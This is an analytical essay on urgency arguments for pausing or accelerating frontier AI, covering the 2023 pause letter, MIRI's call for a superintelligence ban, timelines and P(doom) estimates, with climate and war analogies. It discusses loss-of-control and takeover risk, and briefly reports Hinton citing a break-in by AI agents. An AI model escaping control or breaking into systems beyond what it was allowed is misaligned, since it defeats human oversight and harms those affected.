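# Urgency arguments for pausing AI and for speeding it up

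## What an argument from a closing window claims

Someone who argues from a closing window claims that an action will work only before a certain time, so people must take it by then. Both sides of the dispute over frontier AI argue this way. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. One side wants governments to halt or slow the work while they still can. The other wants it to go faster, because a national lead, or the chance to build the technology at all, may be disappearing. An open letter calling for a six-month pause brought the dispute to a wide public in March 2023. By September 2026 world leaders were arguing about it at the United Nations.

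Thiessen (2026) and Miotti (2026) published opinion pieces six days apart in September 2026. They want opposite things, but both describe a chance that will not come back. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen warned Americans against slowing AI development and losing the race to China. He quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence firm Anduril, on the danger of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti called on governments to ban superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost any intellectual task) without waiting for another warning shot.

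### The premises

Without its subject matter, the argument runs like this:

1. At some time T, something irreversible happens.
2. A given action works only if people take it before T.
3. Missing T would cost more than acting now, on present knowledge.
4. So people should act now.

In Miotti's argument, T is the moment after which governments can no longer prohibit superintelligence, and in Thiessen's it is the moment when a rival's lead becomes self-reinforcing. A reader who rejects any one of the three premises can reject the conclusion while accepting the other two.

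The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), doubts that the AI race has a finish line. He expects the United States and China to keep learning from and copying each other, and he compares the best models to ever faster cars, whose top speed matters to few drivers. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not be good enough. If he is right, the first premise fails in at least most of the economy, because nothing irreversible happens there at T. Thiessen argues that a country that falls behind in AI may stay behind because better AI helps to build better AI, whereas in the Cold War the United States could always close a missile gap by building more missiles. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement.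 Whether Thiessen's first premise holds depends on how fast the process runs and how easily a rival can copy its results.

The second premise fails if the action would not work even before T, or if it would still work after T, in which case there is no deadline. Many people say the first is true of a pause, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other to keep one. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by a group of researchers, disagrees. It proposes halting production of the chips that can train new frontier models, while factories go on making chips that can only run approved ones. It argues that the supply chain makes this conceivable, because only one firm, the Dutch company ASML, sells the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it concludes that such a pause could last a decade or more.

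The argument for building now also depends on the second premise. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and that investors are easily scared off. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, and restarting would be hard. If funding returned easily after a pause, the second premise of this version would be false, whatever one thought of superintelligence.

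The third premise is that *pL* > *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the irreversible event is coming and that the action would avert it, and *L* is the loss if it happens. *C* is the loss from acting now, including the loss from acting wrongly because knowledge is poor. A very large *L* can make the inequality true even when *p* is small, which may be why talk of extinction and permanent defeat is so common in this debate. But *C* can be very large too. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. If *C* is also a permanent loss, the size of *L* no longer settles the matter, and the argument depends on probabilities that are very hard to estimate.

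Saying that people must act before T is also different from saying that they must act now. An action that takes five years to have its effect must begin at least five years before T, while one that takes a week can wait until a week before. Climate researchers make this step explicit. Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University and his colleagues, in work that the University of Oxford reported, looked for a "point of no return", the latest year in which countries could start cutting emissions strongly and still avoid dangerous warming. That year comes well before the dangerous warming. In arguments about AI, it is often unclear which of the two dates a speaker means. Theorists of decision and of emergency politics have also written a good deal about whether people would learn something useful by waiting until the later date.

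### The vocabulary and the people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. Definitions differ over which tasks count and how well the system must do them, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be forecasting different things.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Ideally it is a probability distribution over years, but public discussion tends to reduce it to a single year. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that one of the founders of Anthropic, a leading AI company, thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. "As soon as" marks the early end of a distribution, so a listener who takes 2027 for the most likely date misunderstands the forecast.

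P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are personal judgements with no record of past cases to check them against, and neither figure comes with a date. A P(doom) bears on the third premise, but showing that the time to act is now also requires a timeline.

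A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Brose's claim is similar but weaker, because a country that never catches up with a rival might still be able to defend itself, trade and bargain.

The people who use these terms fall into rough groups. Pause campaigners want a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. Prohibition campaigners such as Miotti want a ban on superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter, also campaigns for restraint. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded to the speeches at the UN by welcoming calls for pacing (slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it), but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.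 Accelerationists argue that companies should build frontier AI faster or under fewer restrictions. Some belong to the "effective accelerationism" movement, but many have never used that label.

AI companies are harder to place, since their leaders warn about AI while building it. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that how humanity acts "over the next year" would matter greatly for the future, as Common Dreams reported. Rodriguez explains that such worries seldom slow a company down by themselves because rivals can release a better model in any week it holds back and take its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow first. Officials are also divided. Some in Washington fear a Chinese lead above all, while Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, saying "it can't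 wait until 2027".

Another group of critics denies that transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake the economy and society, is anywhere near. In their view, no window is closing, so urgency justifies neither pausing AI nor speeding it up.

### Where scholars met the argument before

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued that this might become the only way to escape catastrophic warming. Over the following years, a possible "climate emergency" became a central reason for studying the technique. The usual example was a tipping point, a threshold past which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts into a new state that may be very hard to reverse.

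Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015) examined this case in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*. An emergency intervention can prevent a tipping point only if somebody can forecast it, and the known warning signals do not give a precise time. Slow systems lag behind the warming that drives them. By the time anyone notices an ice sheet tipping, its old state may have been unstable for years, and restoring it would probably require over-cooling the planet. Fast systems such as monsoons are regional, and a global sunshade is poorly suited to fixing a regional failure. Scientists would also have to choose the dose using the same climate models that had failed to predict the tipping. Sillmann and colleagues accept that the danger is real, and most of their objections are to the second premise, that the proposed action would work.

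Sillmann and colleagues' other objection is political. They write that an emergency can only be "declared" and never "discovered", because facts alone do not settle what counts as one. Somebody with authority has to declare it, and that person has interests. The declaration then invites coercive rhetoric, shallow deliberation and the suspension of normal governance. They base this warning on political theory and other kinds of emergency, and did not measure how well anybody deliberated. Horton, one of the group, also argued separately in *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering* (2015) that the scientific evidence for tipping-point emergencies was contested.

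*Climate engineering reconsidered* describes a dilemma about the timing of geoengineering. If countries wait for a warning sign, it may be unreliable or come too late for geoengineering to help. Acting before any sign appears creates new dangers, and it is unclear that the reduction in climate risk would justify them. Choosing an earlier date therefore makes the second premise safer but the third harder to defend.

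Climate politics also supplies the best-documented case of an uncertain date being repeated as a firm one. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned the lower figure into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces earlier steps towards a deadline. Negotiators started from a treaty on "dangerous" interference with the climate and settled on a temperature limit. Scientists converted the limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people may still emit, and then converted the budget into time remaining. A Canadian university and a German research institute put countdown clocks on their websites.

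Asayama and colleagues accept that the deadline gave people a sense of urgency, citing the youth climate movement as evidence. But they worry that policymakers who face a deadline may work to extend it, for instance by allowing temperatures to overshoot the limit for a while, or by using solar geoengineering to hold off warming that only large-scale carbon removal could then prevent. Policymakers may also neglect concerns that the deadline leaves out, such as whether a policy is just. If the date passes and the world goes on much as before, people may conclude that the scientists raised a false alarm. The rhetoric of emergency can also become "stolen rhetoric", which others use to justify measures that the people who first used it never wanted.

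Most of these are predictions, supported in part by psychological research on scarcity, and the commentary offers no data on whether the 12-year message actually had such effects. Not all climate researchers share this distrust of deadlines. Dijkstra says there are "strict deadlines" for climate action, and Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the 12-year deadline both wrong and right. Some of the disagreement disappears once a deadline's conditions are stated. Dijkstra's deadlines depend on a stated temperature target and a stated pace of emission cuts, but the 12-year slogan omitted such conditions.

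The oldest of these literatures is about war. In international relations, a "window" is a shift in the relative power of states that gives one of them a reason to act before it weakens. Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) describes several ways in which windows lead to fighting. A declining state that expects war sooner or later may prefer to fight now. It may doubt any promise its rival makes, because the rival could break the promise once it is stronger. Or it may hurry diplomacy "to unsafe speeds" to settle disputes while it still has the advantage. According to his MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, haste can end negotiations before the parties can agree, as between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, or leave one side no time to warn the other how hard it will fight, as when Germany misread Britain in 1914.

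The crisis of July 1914 shows how short the time can get. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July. On 30 July Russia secretly ordered general mobilisation, which cut short a British attempt at mediation, and on 1 August Germany declared war on Russia. Van Evera uses these nine days mainly to illustrate a related idea, the first-move advantage, where each side gains by striking or mobilising before the other, so both want to hurry. He distinguishes this from a window, where only the declining side wants to hurry and the rising side would rather wait.

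Van Evera claims that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows or false perceptions of them. We can't infer from this count how often windows lead to war, because it leaves out the ones that states let pass. Other scholars dispute parts of his broader account. Dan Reiter, for example, found that only three of the sixty-seven wars since 1815 were pre-emptive, to which Van Evera replies that three major wars in 180 years are reason enough for fear. But the argument about haste does not depend on windows being real, because leaders who wrongly believe that their time is running out will cut talks short just as readily as leaders who are right.

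### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to each of the AI cases, whichever side makes the argument. What is supposed to close? It could be a country's lead, a government's power to say no, the flow of investment, or something else. When does it close, and is that the date of the event itself or the last useful moment to begin? Whose evidence is the date based on? What exactly should people do before then, and could they do it in time? Afterwards, did the event happen, did somebody move the deadline, or did people stop mentioning it?

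## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

In mid-March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more advanced model than the one behind its chatbot ChatGPT. On 29 March, the press reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March, that asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), a report by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, described the letter as a response to GPT-4, whose predecessor had helped to start a race between Microsoft and Google.

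### What was closing, and what the institute wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could keep improving their existing models. During the pause, they and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

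The signatories also wanted AI developers to help policymakers build institutions much faster. They listed regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and bodies able to cope with economic and political disruption. Engineers might settle a watermarking standard in months, but new regulators and liability rules usually need legislation.

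It is harder to tell from the letter what opportunity would be lost by delay. The institute described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked whether to let machines flood information channels with untruth, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. A society could recover from a good deal of propaganda and unemployment, so only the last two questions concern clearly irreversible outcomes, and the letter gives no date for either.

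The institute came closest to giving a date in its reply to OpenAI. The company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast developers increase the computing power they use. The institute answered, "That point is now." It was saying when people should begin to act, not when the irreversible event would come. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, from the institute's newsletter of 31 March, Akhil (2023) wrote that nobody could know with certainty how close AGI was, and gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt."

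The closing window seems to have been the chance to prepare. Companies were improving models faster than anyone was building institutions to govern them, and each new model left less time. Because this claim compares two speeds, it can be right even if AGI is decades away, provided that institutions take decades too, and a date passing without incident could not refute it. It also explains a tension in the letter. The signatories asked for a six-month pause, but they also wanted companies to develop powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Taken literally, that condition has no expiry date, so a company that still lacked such confidence in September 2023 would have had no more right to resume than in March.

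It was also unclear which models the pause would cover. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but suggested no figure. Akhil complained that OpenAI had withheld details about GPT-4, so outsiders would probably have had to guess which models were over the threshold. On the day the news broke, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter also contained no method for verifying a pause.

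### Why six months?

Within days of the letter, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the six-month figure was not a forecast of how long the work would take. There is also no sign that the institute expected a catastrophe by September.

The six-month length may instead have been chosen as one that companies and governments would accept. The same FAQ offers some support for this. The institute responded to fears that other countries would use the pause to overtake by saying that six months was not long enough for them to catch up. In the inequality *pL* > *C*, a short pause keeps *C*, the loss from acting now, small.

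But the reassurance holds only if the pause ends on time, and the letter asked for *at least* six months. If the institutions took two years to build, companies would either resume training before the safeguards existed or stay paused four times as long as the institute had promised was harmless. The institute did not estimate how far behind other developers were, so readers can't tell how long a pause could have lasted before it became risky. It also argued that nobody "wins" by launching a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. That argument applies to a pause of any length, but it will persuade only people who already accept the danger. The figure is also odd as an opening bid, because a negotiator who plans to be talked down does not usually start from a minimum.

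There is better evidence that the pause was meant to gather political will. According to the FAQ, the letter and the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for slower measures. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was then the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious but afraid of looking like Luddites. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the institute, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded.

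Tegmark and Tallinn were speaking in September, and campaigners whose demand has failed have a reason to say they never expected it to succeed. The FAQ and the newsletter are more convincing because they date from the same week as the news. In the newsletter, Akhil recalled the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945, in which physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the United States not to use it to force Japan's surrender. The government used it anyway. Akhil then asked how likely it was that AI labs, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, would pause. An organisation that confidently expected a pause would probably have chosen a different example.

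The request could still have been sincere. The institute wrote that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to stop and coordinate. It believed that they would like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve this pressure. It seems most likely that the institute wanted a pause, did not count on getting one, and chose a length that was easy to defend.

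Of the letter's demands, the government moratorium fits least well with the aim of giving society time to think. The Future of Life Institute objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But if the companies refused to pause, governments would have had to stop a new technology quickly and with very little deliberation of their own, using a vague threshold and no agreed method of verification.

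### The Asilomar precedent

The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources, as a precedent for a pause. Scientists had already halted some experiments because they might be hazardous. At the conference, leading researchers and government experts agreed to prohibit certain experiments and designed rules for the rest. The institute credited this with great later progress in biotechnology and argued that stepping back can speed up a science by building public trust.

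The Asilomar dates fit the proposal for a six-month pause rather well. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues publicly asked for a voluntary halt in July 1974, and the conference met and agreed on provisional rules seven months later, in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued official guidelines only in June 1976, nearly two years after the call for a halt. That matches the Future of Life Institute's admission that work on governance would take longer than the pause, though the provisional rules from Asilomar applied in the meantime.

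The cases also differ in ways that count against the proposal. Berg and his colleagues worked in the field they wanted to halt, and Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. They named particular kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins they did not naturally make, so a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was included. Much of the work also depended on public grants, which a government agency can withhold. In 2023 most of the signatories were asking other people to stop, the threshold was unclear, and the companies had investors to satisfy and competitors who might not stop. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can halt briefly and resume under rules, but weak evidence that competing firms will.

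A footnote in the letter lists other precedents: human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. Most of these have been under lasting bans or tight restrictions. They support the idea that societies can refuse a technology, but offer little evidence about a short pause after which work resumes.

### Signatories, false signatures and refusals

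The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and the heads of several non-profit organisations. According to the FAQ, the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few worked in the industry, including Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

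Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later Akhil claimed more than 30,000, but the Future of Life Institute's 5 May copy of the letter gives 27,565. Akhil's figure may have included unchecked names. The institute admitted in its FAQ that people had maliciously added false names. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, while the sign-up process was still too easy to abuse. By 31 March the institute was vouching for the names at the top of the list, but it is unclear how many of the thousands below them were real.

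The genuine signatories did not all fear the same thing, and the institute said that some did not fully agree with it. In statements the Future of Life Institute collected six months later, Harari compared AI to a fleet of alien spaceships and warned that people might lose control of the planet within a few years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody had stopped language models from making things up. Harari's warning sets a deadline, because people would have to act before machines took control. Marcus described harms that had already begun and that better products or laws could reduce, so it is doubtful that he saw any such deadline.

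OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn published his report. A spokesperson for Anthropic said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety, and referred Kahn to an existing blog post. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). His criticism had some merit, because the institute had defined its threshold vaguely.

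Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the AI company Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that AI was already helping people in education, health care and food. He also argued that only governments could enforce a halt, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent. His first argument is only partly relevant, because the proposal left existing systems alone and would have delayed only the benefits of the next generation of models. His argument about enforcement is stronger, and the institute seems to have partly accepted it, since its own fallback was a government moratorium.

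Several researchers who had long criticised AI companies refused to sign for another reason. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from harms that were already happening. The letter's first footnote cited a paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others as evidence of profound risk. Bender replied that the paper's concerns were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment, not AI being too powerful. The institute answered in its FAQ that it was deeply concerned about present harms too and that people could work on both. A ban on training larger models would still have left the systems that worried Bender in use.

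Many industry leaders who had refused to sign in March publicly acknowledged the danger two months later. On 30 May the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Fortune observed that the new statement dropped the contentious call for a pause. It also committed its signatories to no action or deadline.

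### What followed

No company paused. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, within the six months the pause would have lasted. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, investing heavily in infrastructure to train even larger systems.

Governments did more than the companies. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government and called for standards for evaluating AI systems. In November the United Kingdom held the first global AI safety summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to cooperate on safe and responsible development. In December negotiators in Brussels reached a provisional deal on the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed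 in March 2024.

The American order and the European law delivered only part of the letter's list, including some oversight and testing. Aguirre judged that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned" and that companies faced almost no legal liability when people misused their models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, undoing some of the progress.

The Future of Life Institute claimed in September 2023 that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European law and polls showing public concern. On the letter's anniversary, the institute wrote of an "unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". Tegmark also credited the letter with Senate hearings and a shift in the polls, and told Albergotti that two-thirds of Americans now wanted some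 kind of pause.

Most of this evidence shows only that things happened after the letter. GPT-4 had appeared just before it, and by the end of May the heads of the leading companies were warning of extinction in their own names. Politicians would very likely have held hearings anyway. The European law was already under way. Akhil's newsletter mentions lobbyists trying to keep general-purpose AI out of it, and the FAQ lists the law among the measures the institute had supported. Tegmark did not compare his poll with one from before March, so it can't show that opinion shifted. The clearest direct link the institute offered is that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles, which is much less than starting a global conversation.

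Not every signatory was satisfied with the talk. "No new laws have passed," Marcus wrote in September 2023, adding that there had been plenty of photo opportunities. Others who commented when the six months ended were more hopeful. Bengio praised governments for their openness to dialogue, and the political scientist Danielle Allen was relieved to see public leaders take up the work.

The six months ended on 22 September 2023, and the institute did not set a new date. It recommended audits, a register of large concentrations of computing power, and licences that developers would get only after proving their systems safe. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* reported that Tegmark now wanted companies to stop making models more powerful until they met agreed safety standards. He compared this to medicine, where a company must convince regulators that a drug is safe and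 worth its risks before selling it. Replacing the fixed period with a condition was more consistent with what the letter had said about confidence, but it was also a larger demand, because nobody can say how long companies would need to meet the standards.

### The letter from the distance of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) said this echoed the 2023 letter and acknowledged that nobody had heeded it. Aguirre, by then the institute's president, was hopeful because companies were coming to recognise the need for a pause or slowdown. But he also said that "a runaway to superintelligence" was approaching and, like the 2023 letter, gave no date for it.

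A critic drew the opposite lesson in the same week. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) recalled the letter as a call to stop before runaway AI destroyed humanity, and remarked that three years later "humans are still around". It added that most of the people who once predicted extinction had retreated to predicting mass unemployment, while American unemployment was only 4.3%. This doesn't refute the letter, which never predicted that humanity would be gone by 2026 or any other year. It does show that when an urgent message has no date, readers supply one and then notice that it has passed. Asayama and colleagues feared that a missed climate deadline would look like a false alarm, and the letter came to look like one even though it set no deadline.

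Some of the industry leaders who refused to sign the letter have since changed their position on slowing AI, but not their view of the letter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, but he also held in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. Altman and Musk backed his call, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that Amodei and Altman had not signed the 2023 letter because it was still early days. That matches Amodei's current explanation, but Altman's complaint at the time was that the letter lacked technical detail.

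The three men were asking for something different from the 2023 letter. Amodei's proposal has no fixed period and would let companies keep training models, provided they take enough time to make them safe and outside evaluators confirm it.

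## Short timelines and extinction estimates as reasons to halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the pause letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) noted that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. He argued that making a superhuman system safe, by which he meant only that it would not kill everyone, could well take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from a failed first attempt, because everyone would be dead. If the work took 30 years, a six-month pause would cover one-sixtieth of it.

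Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Governments would track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. He wrote that they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to run some risk of nuclear war. Like the letter, the article compared two speeds and gave no date for superintelligence.

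When readers discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. The loss *C* from acting now includes a possible nuclear war, so a moderate *p* no longer guarantees that *pL* > *C*. Another commenter worried that people would dismiss later alarms if nothing very bad happened for a few years.

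The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but called for far less than Yudkowsky had. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted its preamble, which said the aim was to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to voice. Some later writers have read more into the statement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the signatures to justify assuming that governments would treat AI as seriously as they treated nuclear war in the 1960s. But the statement gives no probability, and someone can want extinction risk to be a priority while thinking extinction very unlikely.

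### The book and the proposed ban

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if anybody built superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, humans would go extinct. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully moderated messages and might respond to a blunt one.

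Yudkowsky and Soares are much less definite about when such AI will be developed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, notes that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would take six years. Soares told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that it could happen that year or take ten years, though probably not twenty. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says its researchers would not be surprised if it took two years or five, but would be if it took more than twenty.

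Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must act while the arrival date of superintelligence is still uncertain, because it may stay uncertain until it is too late. This is a fair answer to critics who demand a date first, but people were just as uncertain about the date in 1960, and hardly anyone would say that governments should have banned superintelligence then. The case for acting now depends on the guess that it would be surprising if superintelligence took as long as twenty years, and MIRI concedes that it used no formal method to reach that guess.

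In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

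Such a ban has no end date, so developers would have to show that they were ready. It also gives the public a say, which neither the 2023 letter nor Yudkowsky's article did, although governments would impose the ban before the public debate had finished. Somebody would have to decide when the conditions for lifting it were met. Finke considers a council of experts for this but expects problems. Governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would see its decision as a limit on their sovereignty. Companies would spend heavily on meeting whatever test it set, whether or not the danger had passed. Finke examined agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies when it should end entirely, so past treaties offer little guidance. Finke suggests a fixed first period, during which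 a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

### "Maybe a year"

By September 2026, some warnings of extinction included timelines. Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said that current models were not an extinction threat.

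Coxon is a useful source on what his colleagues believed, and he had nothing to gain from promoting the company because he left before any of his shares vested. His evidence about the companies' conduct is weaker. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was largely about what the pressure to race would make them do later.

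His deadlines also varied between interviews. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and WIRED that his former colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that he told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die "in the immediate future" unless development slowed. Yet he told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". These statements can all be true, because losing control of AI, making the decisions that lead to that loss and dying from it are different events. But people would have come away with quite different deadlines depending on which interview they read.

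Geoffrey Hinton gave a more precise deadline. At a closed-door briefing he told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year" left and little longer than that, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC News. He meant the time left for useful legislation, and he cited researchers who now expect superintelligence in "only a few years". Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* presented the year instead as the time people had left to control AI.

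Hinton said the matter was urgent because AI had begun to design better AI, and he called a recent break-in by OpenAI's agents a "little Chernobyl". Neither report explains why he gave a deadline of one year. That deadline will pass in the autumn of 2027, but his claim will be hard to check. If Congress has done nothing by then and no disaster has followed, Hinton could still be right that it is too late for action to help.

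### When AGI might arrive

All these warnings combine a timeline with a P(doom), and the two are uncertain in different ways. Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. In July 2026, the pooled forecast of users on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker definition requires a single system to pass a handful of tests, such as imitating a person in a text conversation and learning an old video game. The other definition adds harder tests, including assembling a model car from instructions.

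*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a stricter definition of AGI, requiring it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was 2050. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely, and would be later without that assumption. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

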